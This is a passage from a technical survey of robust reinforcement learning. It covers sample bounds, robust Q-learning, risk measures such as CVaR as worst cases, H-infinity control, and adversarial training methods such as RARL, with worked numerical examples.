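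For total variation and Wasserstein sets, they prove that any positive radius makes the optimal average reward the same from every starting state, even if the nominal model is not weakly communicating. A likely reason is that, for total variation, the bound on $M-m$ approaches $1/\rho$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a better starting state adds only a bounded amount to the total reward, and its effect on the long-run average vanishes.

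They give the first sample bounds under weak communication for both sa- and s-rectangular sets. Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average takes at most about

$$\frac{SA\,H^2}{p_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples from a generative model, where $H$ is the largest lasting advantage, in total reward, of one starting state over another. The factor $1/p_{\min}^2$ is 10,000 if the rarest transition has a probability of 1%. An earlier total variation bound in their comparison has no such factor, but it requires a stronger assumption about how the states connect and covers only sa-rectangular sets.

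### Q-learning without a transition model

The methods described so far estimate and store a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10 million probabilities. Q-learning stores only the estimated value of each action in each state, here 10,000 numbers, and adjusts one of them after every observed transition. In an ordinary MDP, the observed next state gives a correct estimate on average.

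A robust update uses the lowest expected value over a set of distributions, and a single sample gives a biased estimate of it. The earlier risky action has payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its worst-case value at a total variation radius of 0.2 is 5.5. If the learner instead builds the set around each single observation, the adversary moves a fifth of the probability from that observation to the worst state. These estimates average $0.8\times7.5=6$, which is too optimistic. With a chi-squared or KL set, the estimate loses all robustness because a set around a single observed state allows no other state, and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning.

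Jiao and Li (2025), in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct this for total variation by replacing some of the observed next states. When the agent lands in a state with a high value, their algorithm sometimes pretends that it landed in a fixed bad state. In the example, it would replace a third of the 10s with 0s, which restores the average of 5.5. Their method learns from one continuous run under a fixed policy, and needs at most about

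$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\varepsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

steps, where $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the run takes to forget its starting state.

The first term is larger than the best model-based bound by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Ordinary Q-learning cannot avoid this factor, and Jiao and Li think that robust Q-learning cannot either. The result is nevertheless a large advance, because the previous explicit bound for a single run, which was for chi-squared sets, grew with the ninth power of $1/\mu_{\min}$. The new method still requires the fixed policy to keep visiting every state-action pair.

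For small KL sets, Wang and Zhang approximate the inner minimization by the mean next-state value minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. Their algorithm keeps running averages of the value and its square, and one sample per state-action pair is enough to update both without bias. The error relative to the approximate solution shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ in the number of rounds $n$. The approximation adds an error proportional to $\rho$, which more data cannot remove. Their proof requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\rho})<1$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the radius must be below about 0.00005, but they say that the method often works at much larger radii.

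The bounds for generative models, recorded data, average reward and Q-learning all assume finitely many states and actions. Most grow with the number of states and actions or with the rarity of the least visited state-action pair, so they are of little use for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) replaces tables of values with general function approximation and gives sample bounds for several agents that learn by interaction. For KL sets, its analysis needs an additional regularity condition on the solution of the adversary's problem.

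## Risk aversion and robustness to a wrong model

A robust MDP guards against a wrong transition model, but it scores a policy under each model by its mean return. Risk-averse planning takes one model as correct and penalises policies whose returns vary too much between runs or fall too low in some of them. The two aims can lead to different policies, although some of their formulas are identical.

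### Preferences over the spread of returns

Let $Z$ be the return of one run under a known model. The simplest risk-sensitive objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, $\mathbb{E}[Z]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)$. This objective can prefer an option that never does better than the alternative. With $\lambda=0.1$, a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 scores $10-0.1\times900=-80$, while receiving nothing scores 0.

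The entropic risk measure avoids this problem by giving exponentially more weight to lower returns:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(Z)=-\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda Z}\big]$$

For small $\lambda$, the entropic risk measure of the return $R$, $-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda R}]$, is close to the mean minus $\lambda/2$ times the variance. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns. At level 1 it equals the mean of all returns, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

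In the road example, fast driving on ice returned 100 or −60 with equal probability, for a mean of 20. Its CVaR is 0 at level 0.8 and −60 at level 0.5. With $\lambda=0.01$, its entropic risk is about −9.1.

Suppose a firm can send its vehicle over a drawbridge or through a tunnel. The bridge is up half the time, so a trip over it returns 120 or 20 with equal probability, for a mean of 70. Under the nominal model, the tunnel always returns 60. A planner who maximizes CVaR at level 0.5 picks the tunnel, because the bridge scores only 20. If roadworks jam the tunnel on every trip, the risk-averse policy's return drops to 10. A stricter risk level would not have helped, because the nominal model assigns jams zero probability.

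A robust planner whose uncertainty set includes the jammed tunnel picks the bridge, whose mean return is 70 under both models. The bridge's return has a standard deviation of 50 and is only 20 on half of trips.

### Risk measures as worst cases

Suppose outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and return $z_i$. CVaR is then also the lowest mean return over all reweightings that raise no probability by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$:

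$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i z_i\;:\;0\le q_i\le\frac{p_i}{\alpha},\;\sum_i q_i=1\Big\}$$

To minimize the mean, an adversary raises the probability of the worst outcome to the limit, then that of the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities add up to 1. These outcomes had a total original probability of $\alpha$, so the new mean is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original distribution. On the icy road at level 0.8, the adversary raises the probability of a skid from 0.5 to 0.625, and the mean falls to 0.

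For entropic risk, the adversary may choose any reweighting but pays for its distance from the original probabilities:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\lambda(Z)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i z_i+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The minimizing $q_i$ is proportional to $p_i e^{-\lambda z_i}$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the probability of a skid rises to 0.83. The mean return falls to −33.1, and the penalty adds back 24.0, which gives −9.1. Replacing the penalty with the limit $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le-\ln\alpha$ gives a third measure, the entropic value at risk, which is the worst-case mean return over a KL uncertainty set of that radius.

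These are cases of a general theorem that every coherent risk measure is the lowest mean over some closed convex set of distributions. Grand-Clément states it for finitely many outcomes. A risk measure is coherent if higher returns never lower the score, adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the score, doubling every return doubles the score, and a weighted average of two random returns scores at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores. CVaR is coherent, but entropic risk violates the doubling condition, which is why its worst case needs a penalty.

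The formulas match, but the sets have different origins. A statistical uncertainty set shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the set behind CVaR depends only on the planner's attitude to risk. At level 0.5, the CVaR set allows a skid probability of 8% to rise to 16%, whether the 8% comes from 100 trials or 10,000. Events with zero probability in the model also keep zero probability throughout the set, as with the jammed tunnel. A planner who dislikes risk and also doubts the model therefore needs separate allowances for risk aversion and model error.

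### CVaR over road conditions

CVaR can also apply to contexts instead of runs. The planner computes a policy's expected return in each road condition, weights the conditions by their probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and averages the returns over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the probability. EPOpt, a method for training deep policies, uses this kind of objective.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 0.1 | Level 0.01 |
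|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 91.8 | 18 | 0 |
| Careful | 78.3 | 63 | 0 |
| Cautious | 23.45 | 18.5 | 5 |

Level 1 gives the average-case choice, fast driving, and level 0.01 gives the maximin choice, cautious driving. At level 0.1, careful driving is best by a wide margin. The worst tenth of its trips are those on the blocked road and the icy one, so its score is $(0.01\times0+0.09\times70)/0.1=63$. Cautious driving does worse on a normal road than on ice, so the worst tenth of its trips are those on the blocked road and a tenth of those on the normal road.

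Careful driving remains best for every level between about 0.011 and 0.325. The blocked road alone determined the maximin choice, but at level 0.1 the adversary can raise the probability of a blocked road only from 1% to 10%.

The score depends on whether the worst fraction is taken over contexts or over runs. At level 0.05, fast driving scores 16 over contexts, because each icy trip is counted at its mean return of 20. Over runs, it scores −54 if returns on the other two roads are fixed, because skids, which return −60, make up most of the worst 5% of runs.

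### Risk applied at every step

In a sequential problem, a planner can apply the risk measure once to the total return, which is called static risk, or again at every step, which is called nested risk. With nested CVaR, the value of a state satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_a\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\,\big]$$

where the next state $s'$ follows the nominal model. Replacing CVaR by its worst-case form turns this into the robust Bellman equation for an sa-rectangular set, in which no transition probability may exceed $1/\alpha$ times its nominal value. The earlier risky action, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, is worth 5 at level 0.5. The safe action worth 6 is better at every level below 0.625.

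Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved that the robust and risk-averse problems are equivalent for finite horizons, meaning that they have the same optimal action in every state, whatever their parameters. The first theorem assumes that the state and action determine the immediate cost. If costs are random, the equivalence still holds, provided that the robust planner allows a similar set of cost distributions and the risk-averse planner also applies CVaR to each immediate cost. Osogami extended the result to weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. This helps because the adversary for a single low level can give good outcomes zero probability, while a weighted average can keep some probability on them.

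For infinite-horizon discounted problems, Grand-Clément shows that any nested coherent risk measure gives an sa-rectangular robust MDP if the risk at each step depends only on the current state and action. In *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020), Bäuerle and Glauner allow infinite state spaces and unbounded costs. They derive a Bellman equation, prove that optimal policies need no memory, and connect the model to distributionally robust MDPs. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020), they start from the finite-horizon robust problem and find that, for some special uncertainty sets but not all, it coincides with minimizing a coherent risk measure.

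Nested risk measures can be very conservative. Suppose a trip has two stages, each of which independently gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At level 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes in each stage gives no reward, so nested CVaR is 0. Without discounting, the total reward is 20 with probability 0.81, 10 with probability 0.18 and 0 with probability 0.01. Static CVaR at the same level is therefore $(0.01\times0+0.09\times10)/0.1=9$. The nested value is lower because the adversary can make both stages fail with certainty, although the nominal probability that both fail is only 1%.

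Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent learns the outcome. If a single draw at the start decided both stages, and the total return had the same distribution, nested CVaR would be 9 instead of 0. A planner who cares only about the total return has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

Entropic risk is the exception because applying it at every step gives the same score as applying it once, since $e^{-\lambda(r_1+r_2)}=e^{-\lambda r_1}e^{-\lambda r_2}$. Osogami uses this to show that maximizing exponential utility is equivalent to a robust MDP with a KL penalty at each step. (The paper prints the penalty's weight as $\gamma$, its risk parameter, but its own definition requires $1/\gamma$.) Control theorists know a similar link for linear systems. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general assumptions, only entropic risk and its two limits, the mean and the worst outcome,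 combine this consistency with a score that depends only on the distribution of the total reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent must use the risk parameter $\lambda\gamma^t$ at step $t$, so it becomes less risk-averse over time.

### Risk applied once to the total

Static CVaR also corresponds to an adversary, but one with a budget for the whole run. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), the adversary can multiply each transition probability by a factor, as long as the product of the factors along any path is at most $1/\alpha$. The worst expected return then equals static CVaR at level $\alpha$. In the two-stage trip, the adversary can raise the probability of a double failure from 1% to at most 10%.

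Chow and colleagues write the factors as functions of the time and the latest transition, but the equality generally requires factors that can depend on the whole path so far, as in Grand-Clément's version. The budget links transitions in different states and at different times, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Nested CVaR, by contrast, matches a rectangular robust MDP.

Static CVaR can also be time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that was best at the start can look wrong later, even though nothing unexpected has happened. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 returns 10. In state 1, the agent chooses between a safe action that returns 0 and a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability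 0.4.

At level 0.7, a plan to play safe scores 2.9 before the start, and a plan to gamble scores −7.1. If the run then starts in state 1 and the agent applies level 0.7 to what remains, the gamble scores 14.3 and the safe action scores 0. Before the start, the losses and the certain 10s fill the whole worst 70%, so the possible wins of 100 don't affect the score. In state 1, wins make up roughly half of the worst 70%.

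A planner can still commit to the original plan, but the ordinary Bellman equation is not enough to find it. One correct method adds the reward collected so far to the state. Many researchers considered this impractical, because the running total is continuous and has no natural bounds. Chow and colleagues instead added the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1, and claimed that their dynamic program finds the best policy for all levels at once.

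Hau and colleagues refuted that claim with the same example at level 0.5. The best policy takes the safe action and scores 0, but the program gives 4. The program lets the adversary divide the risk budget between the two states, then picks the best action in state 1 for the resulting level, which is the gamble above 0.6 and the safe action below it. A real policy has to choose its action without knowing how the adversary will divide the budget. The program is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, but a finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove its error in optimization.

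Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, show that the problem goes beyond this algorithm. They construct an MDP in which no single deterministic policy that tracks the risk level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

Chow and colleagues' experiment suggests that a CVaR policy can withstand some modelling errors. Their agent crossed a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. They computed one policy to minimize mean cost and another to minimize CVaR at level 0.11, then tested both on 20 maps in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of moving by one cell. In 400 runs, the mean-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's cost was about 4% higher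 (18.878 against 18.137).

They used the dynamic program that Hau and colleagues later refuted, so the policy may not be the best one for its risk level, but this does not affect the failure counts. However, the test favours risk aversion. Moving an obstacle by one cell does much the same harm as a random step towards it, and the policy already kept its distance because of random steps. The drawbridge and tunnel show what happens when the nominal model contains nothing similar to the error.

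### Averaging over a posterior, or over its worst part

With a posterior over transition models, a planner can be averse to model uncertainty while staying neutral about chance within each model:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\,J(\pi,\tilde T)\,\big]$$

Here $\tilde T$ is a model drawn from the posterior and $J$ is the policy's mean return under it. Researchers call such objectives soft-robust, although Grand-Clément notes that the term has several meanings, including planning for the average over a few models and replacing a fixed set with a penalty. At level 1 the objective is the Bayesian average, which offers no special protection against bad models.

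Advocates of soft-robust objectives hope to keep most of the protection of a worst-case policy while giving up less average return. The road example supports this if its three probabilities are a posterior over what the road is like. Compared with fast driving, careful driving raises the mean of the worst tenth from 18 to 63 and lowers the average return by 13.5, while cautious driving lowers the average by 68.35. A planner who maximizes a weighted sum of the average and the level-0.1 CVaR would choose careful driving when the weight on CVaR exceeds about 0.23, and would never choose cautious driving.

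But careful driving offers no protection on the blocked road. This hardly matters when a policy can improve the return there by at most 5. Suppose instead that driving fast or carefully into a blockage returns −1,000. Careful driving then scores −37 at level 0.1, and the planner correctly switches to cautious driving, which still scores 18.5.

That switch depends on the posterior. If the blocked road's posterior probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference added to the icy road, careful driving would appear to score 68.9 and the planner would choose it. Under the correct probabilities, its worst tenth would still average −37. By the worst-case form of CVaR, a score at level 0.1 is a lower bound on average return as long as no model's true probability is more than ten times its posterior probability. Here the blocked road's true probability is a hundred times its posterior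 probability. A maximin planner would choose cautious driving whatever the blocked road's probability, as long as the uncertainty set included that road.

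## H-infinity control as a precursor

In the 1970s, control engineers could compute the controller with the best average performance under an assumed noise model, but a small error in the rest of the system model could make the controlled system unstable. H-infinity control grew out of this problem and treats the error as an opponent's move in a game. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted this idea around 2000 to address the same weakness of the average-case objective.

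### Optimal controllers with almost no margin for error

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator assumes linear dynamics, a quadratic cost, and Gaussian noise in both the system and its sensors. A filter estimates the state from the noisy measurements, and the controller applies a correction proportional to the estimate. If the assumptions hold, no controller has a lower average cost.

When a linear-quadratic controller can observe the state exactly, it keeps the system stable even if the actuator has only half its modelled strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such margin is guaranteed once the controller has to rely on a filter to estimate the state.

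Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, one actuator and one sensor. Let $m$ be the actuator's true strength divided by its assumed strength, $q$ the weight on state errors in the cost, and $\sigma$ the assumed intensity of the noise in the dynamics. With $f=2+\sqrt{4+q}$ and $d=2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$, the system can be stable only if

$$1-\frac{d+f-4}{2df}\;<\;m\;<\;1+\frac{1}{df}$$

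For $q=\sigma=60$, both $f$ and $d$ equal 10, and $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator 2% stronger than expected therefore makes the system unstable. Larger values of $q$ and $\sigma$ shrink the width of this interval towards zero. Engineers had often raised these two quantities hoping to make a controller less sensitive to errors, but Doyle's example shows that this can have the opposite effect.

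The regulator already allows for noise, but only noise that is independent of the controller's actions. An actuator that is too strong adds an error proportional to the controller's action at every step, and these errors can build up in a way that independent noise almost never does.

### A limit on the worst energy ratio

H-infinity control makes no assumption about the distribution of disturbances. Let $w_t$ be the disturbance at time $t$ and $z_t$ the output that the designer wants to keep small, which usually combines the state error and the control effort. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. For a system that starts at rest, the designer looks for a controller that satisfies

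$$\frac{\sum_t |z_t|^2}{\sum_t |w_t|^2}\;\le\;G^2\qquad\text{for every disturbance } w\neq0$$

The smallest $G$ that satisfies this is the H-infinity norm of the controlled system. (Control theorists usually write $\gamma$ for $G$, but here $\gamma$ is the discount factor.) For a linear system, the norm is also the largest factor by which the system amplifies a steady oscillation of any frequency.

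Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, describe the aim as acceptable performance for a family of systems and disturbances, instead of one system with known inputs. They treat the design problem as a dynamic game. Multiplying out the inequality gives

$$\sum_t\big(|z_t|^2-G^2|w_t|^2\big)\;\le\;0$$

The controller tries to make this sum small, and an adversary, who picks the disturbance, tries to make it large. The adversary may use any disturbance but incurs a penalty of $G^2$ for each unit of its energy. The adversary is therefore strong when $G$ is small and has no effect when $G$ is infinite.

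### The game in one dimension

Suppose the state is a single number that the controller wants to keep near zero:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$$

The controller observes $x_t$ and picks the correction $u_t$. The cost at each step is $x^2+u^2-G^2w^2$, without discounting. Because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, the value of the game from state $x$ has the form $px^2$ for some number $p$, which must satisfy

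$$px^2=\min_u\max_w\;\big[\,x^2+u^2-G^2w^2+p\,(x+u+w)^2\,\big]$$

This is a robust Bellman equation with costs in place of rewards. The adversary's best disturbance is $w=p(x+u)/(G^2-p)$, provided that $p<G^2$. If $p$ were larger than $G^2$, pushing the state away from zero would gain the adversary more than it cost, and the adversary would push without limit. Substituting this disturbance turns the last two terms of the bracket into $\tilde p\,(x+u)^2$, where

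$$\tilde p=\frac{p}{1-p/G^2}$$

The controller now minimizes $u^2+\tilde p\,(x+u)^2$. The solution is $u=-kx$ with the feedback gain $k=\tilde p/(1+\tilde p)$, and the value equation becomes $p=1+k$. Eliminating $\tilde p$ and $k$ leaves the Riccati equation, as control theorists call the quadratic equation for the value of such a problem:

$$c\,p^2-c\,p-1=0,\qquad c=1-\frac1{G^2}$$

Its positive solution is $p=\tfrac12+\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac1c}$. The table shows the resulting controllers.

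| Price $G^2$ | Value $p$ | Gain $k$ | Undisturbed cost from $x=1$ | Largest energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary control) | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 4 | 1.758 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 2 (the limit) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At $G^2=2$, $p$ has risen to $G^2$, so the condition $p<G^2$ only just fails. For any smaller $G^2$, the game has no solution. The last column is easy to check, because the worst disturbance for these controllers is a long, steady push in one direction. A push of 1 per step moves the state until the correction cancels the push, at $x=1/k$ and $u=-1$, where the cost is $1+1/k^2$ per step.

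In this example, a more robust controller makes stronger corrections. The ordinary controller removes 62% of a deviation in one step, while the controller at the limit removes all of it. In the road example, the maximin policy was instead cautious and gave up most of the return on a normal road. Planning for the worst case can lead to more or less action, depending on what action can achieve in that case.

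The stronger correction has a higher cost when nothing disturbs the system, 2 instead of 1.618. These are also the average costs per step under independent random noise with a variance of 1, so the stronger correction raises the average cost by 24% while cutting the largest energy ratio by 45%. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies this tradeoff with a disturbance that has a random part and an adversarial part of limited average power. The problem reduces to the ordinary one when the adversarial part is zero and to the H-infinity problem when the random part is zero.

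### From disturbances to model error

The small-gain theorem extends the energy limit from outside forces, such as gusts of wind, to the model errors behind Doyle's problem. The analysis keeps the nominal model and treats the difference between its prediction and the true next state as a disturbance. This disturbance depends on the output and also affects it, so the two form a loop.

Suppose the model error produces a disturbance with at most $\delta^2$ times the energy of the output. The controller ensures that the output has at most $G^2$ times the energy of the disturbance, apart from a fixed amount due to the starting state. Each pass around the loop therefore multiplies the energy by at most $\delta^2G^2$. If $\delta<1/G$, this factor is below 1, so the total energy stays finite and the system remains stable. The designer doesn't need to know the form of the error, which may have memory,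 as when an actuator responds late.

In the one-dimensional example, let the true dynamics be $x_{t+1}=(1+a)x_t+(1+b)u_t$. The disturbance is then $w=ax+bu$, and its square is at most $(a^2+b^2)(x^2+u^2)$. The small-gain theorem guarantees that the ordinary controller tolerates every error with $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ below 0.53, and that the controller at the limit tolerates every error with $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ below 0.71.

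With $a=0.7$ and $b=0$, the ordinary controller multiplies the state by $1.7-0.618=1.082$ at each step, so a small deviation grows without bound. The controller with gain 1 multiplies it by 0.7, so the deviation dies out. The theorem guarantees only stability, though, and the cost of recovering from $x=1$ is about 3.9, nearly twice the cost under the nominal model.

### The same controller from an exponential cost

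As the previous section described, entropic risk equals a worst case with a KL penalty. In linear control, this connection leads to the H-infinity game. In a version of the example without the adversary, $w_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the controller minimizes the average of $e^{\beta C/2}$ instead of the average total cost $C$.

If the future cost from the next state contributes a factor $e^{\beta p(x+u+w)^2/2}$, averaging over the noise gives

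$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\beta p(x+u+w)^2/2}\Big]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta p}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-\beta p}\,(x+u)^2\Big)$$

With $\beta=1/G^2$, the coefficient $p/(1-\beta p)$ equals the $\tilde p$ that the adversary produced. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so the controller is the same. A risk-averse planner who fully trusts the noise model and sets $\beta=1/4$ uses the same gain, 0.758, as an H-infinity designer who assumes no noise model and sets $G^2=4$.

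Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, trace the exponential cost to Jacobson (1973) and its link with the H-infinity norm to Glover and Doyle (1988). By this link, a stabilizing controller has a finite exponential cost exactly when its H-infinity norm is below $1/\sqrt\beta$, so any controller with a finite cost comes with a robustness guarantee. Risk aversion doesn't generally protect against model error, as the drawbridge and tunnel showed, but it does here because Gaussian noise can push the state in any direction by any amount, so no disturbance has zero probability.

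### An actor, a disturber and a critic

The equations above need a known linear model. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (presented in 2000 and expanded into a journal article in 2005), Morimoto and Doya replaced the squared output with an arbitrary reward and learned the solution by trial and error. The agent receives its usual reward plus $G^2w^2$, a bonus for withstanding the disturbance. The agent tries to maximize the discounted total, while a second learner, the disturber, tries to minimize it.

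Their design extends the actor-critic method, in which a critic learns the value of each state and an actor learns the policy:

1. The actor and the disturber each choose an output for the current state and add some random noise to it.
2. The critic compares the result with its prediction. The difference, called the temporal-difference error, is positive if things went better than expected.
3. After a positive error, the actor shifts its policy towards the noise it has just tried, and the disturber shifts away from its own. After a negative error, both do the reverse.

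No step uses a model of the dynamics. A second version of the method uses a model of at least how the action and the disturbance affect the state to compute the best action and the worst disturbance directly from the gradient of the value function.

Morimoto and Doya first tested their method on balancing a pendulum near its upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear and the Riccati equation gives the correct answer. The learned value function converged to that answer, and the actor and disturber came close to it. To keep learning stable, they had to start from a controller that could already balance the pendulum.

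The second test, a nonlinear problem, was to swing a hanging pendulum upright and hold it there. The robust and standard learners both trained on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both succeeded, the standard one in fewer swings. When Morimoto and Doya raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust learner still swung the pendulum up, but the standard one failed.

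Training against a disturbing force can prepare a controller for a heavier pendulum because extra mass acts like a force opposing the motor. The added mass leaves the angular acceleration due to gravity unchanged but reduces the acceleration that the motor can produce. At 3 kg, the effect is the same as a disturbance that cancels two-thirds of the motor's torque. *Hierarchical Decomposition and Min-max Strategy for Fast and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Morimoto's doctoral thesis on the same work, reports that the disturber learned a function with almost the opposite shape to the actor's, which is much like the disturbance that extra mass causes.

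The thesis also varied $G$ and measured the heaviest pendulum that each controller could swing up after training at 1 kg:

| $G$ | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | Standard learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest pendulum (kg) | 2.50 | 2.18 | 2.00 | 1.88 | 1.76 | 1.70 |

The steady trend is better evidence than the single comparison at 3 kg because it matches the theory's prediction that a smaller penalty on the disturbance gives a more robust controller. All these controllers used the model-based version. Learning was harder without a model because it was unclear whether the actor's noise or the disturber's had caused the critic's error, so Morimoto trained the two in turns. The resulting controller handled a mass of 1.3 kg with a friction of 0.2, which the standard model-free controller could not, but this is a much smaller change than in the 3 kg test.

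Results were weaker on a harder task, in which a simulated robot with three links and two joints had to stand up from lying down. At the friction used in training, it succeeded in 27 of 100 trials with standard learning and in 17 with robust learning. At six times that friction, it succeeded in 11 with standard learning and again in 17 with robust learning. At these rates, the robust controller succeeds more often overall only if the higher friction occurs in more than 62.5% of trials. The difference between 11 and 17 could also be due to chance.

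### What later reinforcement learning kept

The lasting contribution was the idea of representing model error as a force that a second learner controls. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applied this idea with deep networks, citing control methods as its inspiration. *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks* (2021) retained the direct calculation of the worst disturbance, deriving formulas for disturbances of the state, action, observation and model. Its tests used a physical cartpole and a physical Furuta pendulum, which swings from a rotating arm, with weights added to change their dynamics.

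The stability proofs from H-infinity control did not carry over to Morimoto and Doya's reinforcement learning algorithms, which Zhang and colleagues note came without theoretical analysis. In the linear problem, a designer can check the Riccati solution to confirm that the energy limit holds, but a neural network has no such equation.

Even in linear problems, a learning algorithm can lose the robustness guarantee on the way to a good solution. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found that the popular method of improving the two players in turn can easily destabilize a linear system. In the one-dimensional example with $G^2=3$, the game has a solution with a gain of about 0.82. But if training starts from the ordinary gain of 0.618, the largest energy ratio is 3.62, which exceeds $G^2$, so a disturber that optimizes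 first can increase its payoff without limit. It learns to push the state further and further from zero, and the actor then has to learn from an unstable system.

The cost also does not always show when a controller is close to breaking the energy limit. In ordinary linear control, the cost rises to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so an algorithm that keeps lowering the cost stays in the safe region. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2019 that the exponential cost lacks this property. At $G^2=4$ in the example, a gain below about 0.577 breaks the energy limit, yet the cost per step rises only from 2.3 at the best gain to 3.4 at that boundary, and one large update can cross it. They proved that two update rules, natural policy gradient and Gauss-Newton, never leave the safe region and converge to the best controller, though the proof covers only linear systems.

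For nonlinear systems, some researchers have tried to learn a proof of stability along with the policy. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a second network to represent a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that must keep falling as the system returns to its target. On a simulated cartpole, the agent recovered from impulses four to six times as strong as its maximum control input, while the other methods almost always failed. The theory guarantees stability if the learned function satisfies certain conditions at every state, but these can be checked only at the states sampled during training.

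## Training robust policies with deep networks

A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so no program can store a separate value for each. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. An actor network maps states to actions, and often a critic network estimates values. Training adjusts both in small steps along the gradient of an objective. Much of the research uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose standard tasks include making a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker move forward.

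### Why robust value iteration does not carry over

The robust Bellman equation requires finding the lowest average payoff over a set of next-state distributions. A physics simulator produces one next state at a time, not these distributions, and a set built around a single observation gives a biased estimate, as in robust Q-learning.

Approximation can also prevent convergence. Robust value iteration converges because each sweep shrinks the largest error across all states. A network cannot set each state's value separately, so fitting it to the new values can increase that error again.

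Suppose two states never give any reward, so their true values are 0, and an approximator with one parameter $w$ assigns them the values $w$ and $2w$. Under the nominal dynamics, both states lead to the first. With $\gamma=0.9$, the new target for both is $0.9w$, and the least-squares fit multiplies $w$ by 0.54 in each round, so the estimates converge to 0. Suppose instead that an adversary can choose either state as the next one. If $w$ starts below zero, the second state has the lower estimate, so the adversary always picks it. The targets become $1.8w$, and each fit multiplies $w$ by 1.08. The estimates fall without limit, although exact robust value iteration would converge to 0.

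Training a policy and an adversary together by gradient steps avoids the inner minimization, but the two may never converge. Suppose a robot leans by an amount $x$, the wind pushes by an amount $y$, and the return is $xy$. The game's solution is $x=y=0$. If the robot takes gradient ascent steps and the wind simultaneously takes gradient descent steps, both with a step size of 0.1, then $x^2+y^2$ grows by 1% per step and $(x,y)$ spirals away from the solution.

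### Adversaries that push the robot or take over its controls

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto and coauthors trained a policy against a second network that applies forces to chosen points on the robot's body. The method is known as RARL. Both networks observe the current state, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Training repeats two steps:

1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulator with both networks, and improve the policy for several updates.
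2. Hold the policy fixed and improve the adversary in the same way.

The adversary picks its force without seeing the policy's current action, so the same force applies whichever action the policy takes. The uncertainty set is therefore s-rectangular. For each state, it contains all the transitions that some random choice of permitted forces can produce. The limit on the force acts as the set's radius.

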